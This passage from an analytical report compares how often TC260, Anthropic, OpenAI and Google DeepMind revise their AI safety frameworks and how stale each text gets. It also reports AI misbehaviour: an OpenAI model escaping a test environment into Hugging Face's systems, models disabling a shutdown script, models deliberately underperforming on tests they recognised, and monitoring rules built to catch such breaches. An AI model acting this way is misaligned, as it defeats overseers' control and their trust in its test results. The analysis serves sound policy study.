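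TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (January 2026) shows another limit of the fast channel. It offers general advice on AI applications in every industry, from early planning to retirement, and further guides in the series are meant to cover particular industries. It recommends that organisations repeat their safety tests every year, and return to the planning stage if a serious incident or a marked change in the system shows that the original safety design no longer works.

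The draft relies heavily on other documents, and not all of them were ready. For grading an application's risk, it refers to the relevant national standards without giving a number or title. TC260 had invited organisations to help write a standard on that subject only the previous September. For advice to users, the draft cites a guide that has placeholder letters instead of a number. For identifying risks, it cites version 2.0 of the Framework, which version 3.0 replaced eight months later. TC260 can write a guide quickly, but if the guide takes its definitions and grades from slower documents, it can't be complete until they are finished.

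Some of TC260's slower work is also progressing. Its working group on AI security held its third full meeting of the year on 18 July 2026, and Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reported afterwards that safety standards for six sectors were about to go out for public comment. Three full meetings in under seven months suggest that the committee isn't neglecting its drafts; the time is taken up by the stages between meetings.

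### The planned AI law

While TC260 writes standards, China has been considering a general law on AI. In October 2025 it took the smaller step of amending the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since the law took effect in 2017. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. Concordia AI found no new obligations for developers in the article, and saw the amendment as part of a strategy of adding AI to existing laws instead of passing a separate one.

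Official statements in 2026 suggest that China is moving towards a separate AI law after all. In its legislative plan for the year, the State Council called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on an "Artificial Intelligence Law". That report comes from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest of news from other outlets.

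Neither statement included a date for adoption, so the promise to accelerate is weak evidence of speed. In mid-October 2026, Concordia AI was covering non-binding draft AI laws written by experts, which have circulated in China for some time. The law therefore remains at an early stage, at least in public.

### Does speed fall as binding force rises?

The table below compares these documents. For finished documents that had a public draft, drafting time is the period from that draft to the final version, which excludes any earlier work.

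| Document | Legal weight | Drafting time | Revision interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 Framework | None | Unknown, probably under a year per version | 371 days, then 364 days |
| Practice guide on AI emergencies | None of its own | Unknown | No second version known |
| Draft practice guide on agent interaction | None of its own | Unknown; two weeks of consultation | Not applicable to a draft |
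| Draft practice guide on AI applications | None of its own | Unknown; draft dated January 2026 | Not applicable to a draft |
| TC260-003 on generative AI | None of its own, but supports a binding regulation | At least 141 days | 421 days until a national standard built on it |
| GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI | Voluntary, though regulators can refer to it | At least 343 days, plus 190 to entry into force | No second version known |
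| Mandatory standard on agents | Compulsory | 18 months planned, to December 2027 | Not yet published |
| AI law | Binding | No public deadline | Not yet adopted |

The table broadly supports the sceptics, since documents with more binding force take longer. The comparison between TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 is the best evidence, because the same committee produced both on the same subject, but as different types of document. However, the national standard did more than restate the earlier text, so its formal status can't account for the whole difference.

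The rules on labelling AI-generated content don't fit the pattern, and they show that a mandatory AI standard can overtake a voluntary one. In January 2025, four months after the first Framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the rules. By mid-October, Sheehan and Singer reported, the authorities had finished some of these standards and put them into effect. The main one, the mandatory GB 45438-2025, was in force before the voluntary GB/T 45654, which TC260 had first published as a draft in May 2024. Drafting the labelling standards may have taken longer than the nine months from January to October, because work may have begun before the plan appeared.

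Labelling is an easier subject than agent security, since a regulator can check fairly simply whether a video carries a label. The schedules in the June 2026 notice also suggest that harder subjects take longer. All 29 standards are compulsory, yet the time allowed ranges from eight months for electric wheelchairs to 18 for agents. Compulsory standards go through extra consultation and approval stages, but how well people understand the subject and how much they disagree about it seem to affect the timing at least as much. That would make standards for frontier AI slow to write, because the subject is poorly understood and disagreement is common.

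Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn advisory documents into binding standards much faster than the United States would. The labelling case supports their prediction. The agent standard will be a harder test, and a delay beyond December 2027 would be evidence against it.

China's binding AI standards are too new to show how quickly it can correct one after the technology changes. The record for other products is discouraging. Of the 29 projects in the Standardization Administration of China's notice, 24 revise existing mandatory standards, mostly for woodworking and farm machinery. The standards they replace date from 2003 to 2014, so the newest is about 12 years old. Such machinery changes less than AI models do, and a list of standards due for revision will naturally contain old ones. But if the agent standard arrives on time and then follows the same pattern, its first revision would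 come around 2040.

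## How often do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026. Google DeepMind has published at least four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI has published two of its Preparedness Framework. By this count, Anthropic revises far more often than TC260, and OpenAI less often. But Anthropic's lead disappears if only complete new editions are counted, and OpenAI has recently been changing its safety rules in documents with other names.

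### The version histories

Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow because the RSP has a changelog at the back. OpenAI released its framework as a "beta" on 18 December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. OpenAI's main document on severe risks kept that label for almost 16 months, until the second version came out on 15 April 2025.

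*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework on 22 September 2025. The company announced version 3.1 on 17 April 2026 by adding two short paragraphs to the same post. The post doesn't give dates for the first two versions, which are usually dated 17 May 2024 and 4 February 2025.

| Version | Date | Days since previous version | Main change | Type |
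|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version | – |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | New thresholds, less frequent testing | Substantive |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New threshold for weapons of mass destruction | Substantive |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Narrower security standard | Substantive |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite | Substantive |
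| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | Clarification, but borderline |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Substantive |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised threshold for novel weapons | Substantive |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Automated research threshold revised again | Substantive |
| OpenAI beta | 18 December 2023 | – | First version | – |
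| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 | New risk categories, two thresholds | Substantive |
| Google DeepMind 1 | 17 May 2024 | – | First version | – |
| Google DeepMind 2 | 4 February 2025 | 263 | Exploratory levels for deceptive reasoning | Substantive |
| Google DeepMind 3 | 22 September 2025 | 230 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Substantive |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 | Lower capability levels to track | Substantive |

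Anthropic's average interval between versions is 128 days, but it averaged 222 days up to version 3.0 and 34 days over the next four versions. Its longest interval, 392 days, exceeds both of TC260's. Google DeepMind's intervals have varied less, each a little shorter than the one before.

OpenAI's second version was 490 days old when the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again. No third version seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026, when the second was 599 days old. TC260 published two new versions of its Framework in that time.

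### Which revisions changed a duty?

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made large changes and are clearly substantive. Anthropic called versions 2.1 and 2.2 minor, but they are also substantive because version 2.1 added a threshold and version 2.2 narrowed a security duty. The four updates after version 3.0 are harder to classify as substantive or minor.

In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. Version 3.0 had described AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the speed at which models improve or how much each researcher gets done. Anthropic chose the first meaning. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, so a model might have crossed the threshold sooner under the second meaning.

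Anthropic says on its website that version 3.1 didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledges "some substantive changes" in the changelog. The table lists this version as a clarification because Anthropic's stated aim was to express what it had meant all along. A stricter reader could reasonably count it as a substantive change.

Anthropic revisited the same threshold in version 3.4. In the policy's example of a doubled rate of progress, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so two years' progress in one year would be a gain of about 81-fold. In July the company added that only the overall rate counts. If growth in computing power slowed and AI sped up research just enough to compensate, progress would be much faster than without AI, but the model would not cross this part of the threshold because the overall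 rate would be unchanged.

Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a constant rate of progress isn't a sign of that. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It changed the definition twice in the 134 days after version 3.0, so its recent pace of revision is partly due to fixing a new text.

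Other changes in these updates are substantive, though mostly procedural. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to give completely unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance. It also requires the company to disclose when it has redacted a public report, which it was already doing.

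The four updates adjust when a threshold is met, or how Anthropic writes, shares and reviews its reports. None lists a new safeguard for the company's models. Each update is much smaller than a typical annual revision of the TC260 Framework, which covers dozens of measures.

Google DeepMind already reviewed a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level, before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical levels. The third version of its framework also requires this review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas so that the company can spot less extreme risks sooner. This change counts as substantive here because it gives the company more to test for, although Flynn and colleagues' updated post doesn't specify what happens when a model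 reaches one of the new levels.

OpenAI has revised its framework once, in 2025, and the changes were large. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It also tied specific duties to two thresholds and created a second list of risks that need more research, including models that deliberately underperform in tests. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates from December 2023. That is fair to the basic design, since the beta already used risk levels to restrict release and development, but it understates the 2025 changes.

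A count of revisions also doesn't show their direction. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left it to other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for AI that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Each change was part of one substantive revision, but the companies moved in nearly opposite directions.

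### How the ranking changes

The table counts revisions from 9 September 2024, when TC260 published the first version of its Framework, to 5 December 2026. The start date is fair because all four documents existed by then. A new edition is a version with a new whole number, such as 2.0 or 3.0. The figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind run only to July 2026, so they are minimums.

| Author | All revisions | Substantive revisions | New editions | Days between editions since the first |
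|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 2 | 392, 497 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 2 | 263, 230 |
| TC260 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 371, 364 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 484 |

Removing the one clarification barely changes the ranking, but counting only new editions drops Anthropic from a clear first place to a tie with Google DeepMind and TC260. Google DeepMind has the shortest time between editions, and TC260 comes second, ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI.

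Version numbers are an imperfect guide because each organization chooses its own. Anthropic could have called version 2.1 a new edition, and TC260, a Chinese government committee, uses a new whole number every year regardless of how much its framework has changed. Still, the comparison weakens the claim that companies revise faster simply because they are companies. OpenAI doesn't have to hold a public consultation or satisfy a ministry, yet it has revised its named framework less often than TC260 has.

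Anthropic can make small corrections faster than TC260. Readers noticed the ambiguity about AI research only after version 3.0 came out on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published the correction on 2 April, so drafting it took at most 37 days. If somebody had found a similar ambiguity in version 2.0 of the TC260 Framework soon after its release in September 2025, they would have waited nearly a year for the next version. TC260 could have explained its meaning sooner in a practice guide, but the unclear wording would have remained in the Framework itself.

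Larger revisions take companies longer. By 5 December, 109 days after its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI had not published a new Preparedness Framework. TC260 took 141 days to turn the public draft of its technical document on generative AI into a final text. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, because TC260's excludes the time before the first draft and OpenAI's hasn't ended. Even so, a company rewriting its own rules under pressure doesn't seem much faster than a committee writing a document without legal force.

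### Why the companies revise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has allowed for revisions from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepts that people could easily have got a different impression. Anthropic gave a similar reason for version 3.0, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Whether such reasons are sincere is disputed.

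Experience with the policy explains more of the changes in version 2.0. Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six because the shorter cycle "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic said the round that ended three days late had benefited from the extra time.

Anthropic reported that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. Tests without these techniques can make a model look less dangerous than it is, so a company may learn less from running them four times a year than from running better tests twice.

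The argument for six months in particular is weaker. Anthropic could have hired more testers and kept the three-month cycle, and a longer interval gives a dangerous ability more time to go unnoticed. But the RSP had also required a full assessment from the start whenever a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold. A much larger model wouldn't have to wait six months for its tests. The extra delay therefore mattered mainly for gradual improvements that Anthropic made to a model after its initial training.

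OpenAI took the opposite approach six months later. It had found that progress in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and concluded that testing had to keep up. It uses a growing set of automated tests, which it can run frequently, alongside slower studies led by experts. This avoids some of the trade-off between speed and quality that troubled Anthropic, provided the automated tests measure the right abilities. OpenAI says the expert studies are partly meant to check that they do.

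Version 2.0 of the RSP also stopped naming the tests Anthropic would use, because the company's most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them in advance had become impractical. Instead, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. This was a small version of the pacing problem, since even a company board, which is much smaller and quicker than a legislature, was too slow to approve technical details that changed every few months.

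For the same reason, Anthropic removed several numbers from the policy. The first version specified how much computing power testers should use to bring out a model's abilities, and called for a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and a dangerous threshold. By October 2024 the company had decided that the science of testing couldn't support a precise buffer. This suggests that the first version included details nobody yet knew how to get right, which is a mistake sceptics usually expect governments to make.

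Google DeepMind gives more general reasons for its revisions. Flynn and colleagues cite work with outside experts, lessons from using earlier versions and changes in industry best practice. They link only some changes to specific causes. For instance, the manipulation threshold builds on the company's research into how AI systems manipulate people.

### Rules outside the main documents

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has set out many of its plans in two other kinds of document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments". The board must approve any change to the RSP, but the RSP only requires Anthropic to share the Roadmap with the board, the Trust and its staff, and to publish a redacted version.

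Anthropic first revised the Roadmap on 2 April 2026, the same day as version 3.1 of the RSP. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects, so it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work itself. It had also finished an internal report on how changing the way it retains data could improve its safeguards. These updates are probably better evidence of the company's safety work that spring than the new wording in version 3.1, but a count of RSP versions leaves them out.

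Risk Reports, the second kind, come out every three to six months and assess the dangers of Anthropic's models and the safeguards in place. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company can change the details of a safeguard between versions of the RSP as long as the protection stays at least as strong, and it reports such changes in the next Risk Report.

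Anthropic had already created a duty outside the RSP. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of the RSP. The existing RSP called for a similar analysis only once a model crossed a threshold for AI research, and Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 did not. It wrote the report anyway because it was finding that judgement increasingly difficult and subjective.

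These faster-changing documents are easier to weaken as well as to improve. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a Roadmap goal merely because it is failing to meet it, but the decision remains Anthropic's. Williams and Freund value the added transparency but note that the Roadmap and Risk Reports still rely largely on the company's own account. The RSP requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the Trust asks for one, or when the report covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and its public version leaves out important information.

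Counting versions misses even more of OpenAI's changes. In July 2026, one of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, a change that news reports called a rewrite. The statement also described several new rules already in force.

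One of these rules applies to any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. If the system flags a serious breach and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power an activity uses. After determining in early August that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

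OpenAI's rule that can stop a training run is at least as substantive as anything in Anthropic's versions 3.1 to 3.4, but it doesn't count as a new version of OpenAI's framework. In the August statement, OpenAI does not promise to tell the public if it later relaxes the rule, whereas Anthropic must record every change to the RSP in its changelog.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI made this judgement under its April 2025 framework, which it had expected to update before any model reached that threshold. On this point, the revision came too late by OpenAI's own standard, but the old threshold was still clear enough for the company to classify the model and require stronger safeguards.

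OpenAI then published two more documents, on 28 September and 18 November. In the first, initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier training, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an aspiration. The second, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A model moves to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards.

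During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour. After release, it relies more on the model's training, on filters that block dangerous requests and on investigating misuse. The April 2025 framework, by comparison, requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level.

OpenAI published three documents about its safety rules in 92 days without issuing a new version of its framework. That summer, TC260 published three documents on AI agents within 75 days, including version 3.0 of its Framework. A fair comparison has to count such documents for both organizations, and neither then looks clearly faster in 2026.

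## How out of date is each text, and who wrote down new risks first?

Even a rule-writer that publishes on schedule works from old evidence. Suppose the drafters stop taking in new evidence D months before publication and publish a replacement every T months. The newest evidence in the document is D months old on publication day and D + T months old just before the next version appears. Its average age over that period is D + T/2 months.

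If a text comes out once a year after six months of drafting, its evidence is 12 months old on average and 18 months old at worst. If the author instead replaces the text every two months, after one month of drafting, its evidence is 2 months old on average and 3 months old at worst. Both drafting times are assumptions, meant to resemble those of a committee like TC260 and a company making small corrections.

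Shortening the drafting time can lower a text's average age as much as publishing more often. The author who publishes yearly could cut the average age from 12 months to 9 either by publishing twice a year or by keeping the annual schedule and drafting in three months.

### The actual ages

The formula assumes even intervals, but Anthropic's are very uneven. Its versions have come out 128 days apart on average, so the formula gives an average age of 64 days, ignoring drafting time. The actual average up to 5 December 2026 is 125 days. Two long gaps, before versions 2.0 and 3.0, make up more than half of the RSP's existence, so someone who read it on a random day would probably have done so during one of them.

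The table gives ages in days, counted from each author's first version to 5 December 2026. It excludes drafting time and treats Anthropic's July version and Google DeepMind's April version as each company's newest.

| Author | Average age, counting every version | Average age, counting only new editions | Age of newest version on 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 117 | 169 | 232 |
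| Anthropic | 125 | 205 | 150 |
| TC260 | 169 | 169 | 82 |
| OpenAI | 274 | 274 | 599 |

The second column of figures better shows the age of passages that the small updates didn't change. When Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May, for example, most of the surrounding policy still dated from February. By that measure, TC260's text has been about as up to date as Google DeepMind's and more up to date than the other two.

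Drafting time could reverse this. If TC260 takes six months to draft a text and Anthropic takes one, the evidence behind TC260's text has been about 350 days old on average, and the evidence behind Anthropic's about 235 days old, even counting only new editions.

A passage in version 3.0 of the TC260 Framework suggests that six months is too long for at least some of the text. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, TC260 mentions a model that escaped its test environment and broke into a real outside system to improve its test results. TC260 names no company, but the description fits the OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. If TC260 meant that incident, it was still adding evidence less than eleven weeks before publication. It may have finished the rest much earlier, since adding a paragraph about an incident is easier than rethinking a list of countermeasures.

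### From months to doublings

A year-old text is a bigger problem if models have changed a lot in that year. METR, an evaluation non-profit, tracks that change with the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed 50% of the time.

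To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

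In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table converts the ages of the two invented texts into doublings at each rate.

| Text | Age of evidence | Doublings at 131 days | Doublings at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, six months' drafting | 12 months (average) | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Annual, six months' drafting | 18 months (worst) | 4.2 | 6.2 |
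| Two-monthly, one month's drafting | 2 months (average) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Two-monthly, one month's drafting | 3 months (worst) | 0.7 | 1.0 |

At the faster rate, a reader of the annual text would on average face models that can complete tasks 17 times as long as the models its drafters knew about could. Just before the next version, the factor would be about 70. For the two-monthly text, it would never be much above 2.

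The growth rate behind these multiples seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the table doesn't use those horizons.

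The choice of tasks makes more difference. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the trend is poor evidence about how well AI can help with biological weapons or manipulate people.

A doubling isn't a fixed amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimated the time horizon of early versions of GPT-4 at under 4 minutes, so some of the growth since 2023 came from this easier range. Today's best models are well past it, so another doubling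 probably represents more progress than some of the earlier ones did.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are far tidier than real work. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted.

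If Naam is right, the table overstates how quickly a text about AI in ordinary workplaces goes out of date. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks. Breaking into a computer is more like METR's tasks than a research project is, because the attacker can tell straight away whether the break-in has worked.

METR's estimate is itself ten months old, and its method works less well on newer models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

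Growth may also be speeding up. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If the doubling time fell from 89 days to 45, the annual text would on average be eight doublings behind, and the two-monthly text would still be fewer than one and a half behind. A committee with a fixed calendar would then fall further behind each year.

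### What TC260 added in 2025 and 2026

An annual text can keep up only if each new version covers what has changed. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar CCTV News interviewed, says version 1.0 concentrated on risks inherent in the technology and risks that come from applying it. According to Wen, version 2.0 put more emphasis on knock-on effects, including those on employment and ethics, and proposed basic principles for trustworthy AI.

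TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already had a section on ethical risks, which covered discrimination and changing attitudes to employment. The five-grade scale in version 2.0 was probably a bigger change, because it let TC260 ask for more where the danger is greater.

Version 3.0 builds on the grading. TC260 now grades risks by where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is, and matches countermeasures to the grade. It also gives AI agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, their own categories.

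TC260 describes four main ways an agent can go wrong. Someone may steal its credentials or give it too many permissions, it may misread its goal, an attacker may tamper with a tool it relies on, or its stored memory may become corrupted. The risks of embodied AI range from faulty sensors to people becoming emotionally dependent on a care robot. Wen thinks both sets of risks were added because what an agent does online can now directly affect the physical world.

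TC260's treatment of loss of control changed even more between the first version and the third. In 2024 TC260 listed it last among the ethical risks, under a heading about AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future", and mentioned AI becoming self-aware and AI copying itself. In 2026 TC260 covers much of it under faults in the models themselves, and cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task and models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it.

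TC260 also widened the list of harms that call for timely action. Version 1.0 covers threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development.

On cyberattacks, version 1.0 describes people using AI to write malicious code, send phishing emails and find weaknesses in software. Version 3.0 adds the risk that an agent will start an attack on its own while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 says this could cause a large security incident without warning, and that defences relying on fixed rules may fail against AI-driven attacks.

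These changes are substantial, and most follow developments in AI. TC260 also covers many subjects that the developers' frameworks leave out because those frameworks concentrate on severe risks. In both versions, for example, TC260 counts foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a risk to AI's supply chain.

### Six risks compared

The next table shows when each framework first named a risk and when it first attached a specific measure, meaning an instruction to test for that risk or do something particular about it. "Both" means that the framework did the two in the same version. The TC260 comparison relies mainly on versions 1.0 and 3.0, so some items listed under 3.0 may have appeared a year earlier.

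| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Both in 1.0 (2023) | Both in the beta (2023) | Both in 1 (2024), for biological weapons | Both in 1.0 (2024) |
| Cyberattack | Named in 1.0 (2023); assessed from 2.0 (2024), without a threshold | Both in the beta (2023) | Both in 1 (2024) | Named in 1.0 (2024), with general limits on misuse |
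| Loss of control | Both in 1.0 (2023) | Both in the beta (2023) | Both in 1 (2024) | Named in 1.0 (2024); monitoring and emergency response by 3.0 (2026) |
| Automated AI research | Both by 2.0 (2024) | Both in the beta (2023) | Both in 1 (2024) | Named in the preface to 3.0 (2026), without a threshold there |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Both in the beta (2023); removed in 2 (2025) | Both in 3 (2025) | Both in 1.0 (2024) |
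| AI agents | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category | Named in 2.0 (2025); management framework in 3.0 (2026) |

The companies come first in most rows, partly because they started first. Anthropic's first version is almost a year older than TC260's. TC260's first version already named four of the six risks, so it can't have been far behind in recognising them. The two it left out, automated AI research and agents, are better evidence of who notices new risks sooner, but one suggests the companies do and the other suggests TC260 does.

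Automated AI research is the sceptics' best example. In December 2023, OpenAI's beta framework had a risk level for models that could carry out AI research entirely on their own. Google DeepMind included machine-learning research among its critical capabilities in May 2024, and Anthropic had a threshold for it that October. TC260 raised the subject in September 2026, 23 months after Anthropic and 33 months after OpenAI. It writes in the preface to version 3.0 that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human foresight and control.

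TC260 is ahead on agents, since none of the three developers treats them as a separate category in its framework. Its lead is narrower than it looks, because the companies cover the most serious things an agent might do under other headings, such as autonomy and cyberattack, and OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 covers models that use tools. Much of what TC260 lists under agents, such as excessive permissions and tampered plug-ins, is ordinary computer security. A bank that wants to let an agent handle its payments would find this list more useful than a threshold for catastrophic cyberattacks, but the list adds less to the rules for the most dangerous models.

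Neither side was consistently ahead on manipulation. OpenAI was the first to track persuasion, but dropped it five months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. TC260 had covered a related danger, which it called "cognitive warfare", since 2024. During the five-month gap, TC260's Framework appears to have been the only one of the four texts with a measure on the subject.

The three texts don't describe quite the same danger. TC260 focused on propagandists who use AI to spread fake news or interfere in another country's affairs. It called for better technology to detect AI-generated content, and for strict measures against AI systems that build profiles of their users' personalities and preferences. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns how good a model is at changing people's beliefs and behaviour, so a model could cross it before any propagandist used it.

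### Naming a risk and acting on it

Naming a risk first helps little if nobody can tell what to do about it. TC260 was fairly concrete about weapons from the beginning. In Version 1.0, it told developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data, and called for better tracing of how people use AI systems, to prevent their use in making such weapons. Developers could act on the first instruction immediately. But TC260 included no test of whether a model had learned dangerous knowledge anyway, and didn't set a level of ability at which stronger protections should begin.

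One advantage of general wording is that it ages slowly. In 2024 TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make these weapons. That warning is just as accurate today, although at METR's faster rate models have gone through about nine doublings since. But Anthropic had to redefine its more exact threshold for automated AI research twice within five months. The staleness calculation therefore matters most for specific tests and numbers, and much less for a list of risks.

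The exact threshold is also the one outsiders can use. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, compared the threshold's definition with a METR investigation of AI's effect on research at Anthropic and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Whether or not Cotra is right, the company has to answer an argument based on its own published definition. Nobody could make the same argument from TC260's preface, which calls for vigilance but sets no threshold.

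A Chinese official has acknowledged that some necessary tests are missing. Wang Zhiwei is a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, which helped write version 3.0. Three days after its release, CCTV News reported Wang as saying that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safety guardrails. TC260 lists all three problems in version 3.0 and had already warned about poisoned data and backdoors in 2024.

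## Do standards committees know enough to set duties at the frontier?

Wang's complaint is about tests, but rule-writers also need people who understand how the models work, and access to unreleased models and companies' own results. Sceptics who say governments know too little usually mean all of these at once. The distinction matters because a ministry with enough money can hire engineers but can't buy a test that nobody has invented.

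### Who sits at the drafting table

TC260 doesn't seem short of engineers. Its January 2026 draft guide on AI applications names 51 people and 22 organisations as drafters. Fourteen of the organisations are state institutes or laboratories, two are state-owned banks, and six are technology companies: Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Xiaomi, Kuaishou and ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine. The state institutes include the national computer emergency response centre, a body that evaluates the security of IT products, and information centres from the education and health authorities. Staff at these information centres presumably know more about schools and hospitals than about training a frontier model.

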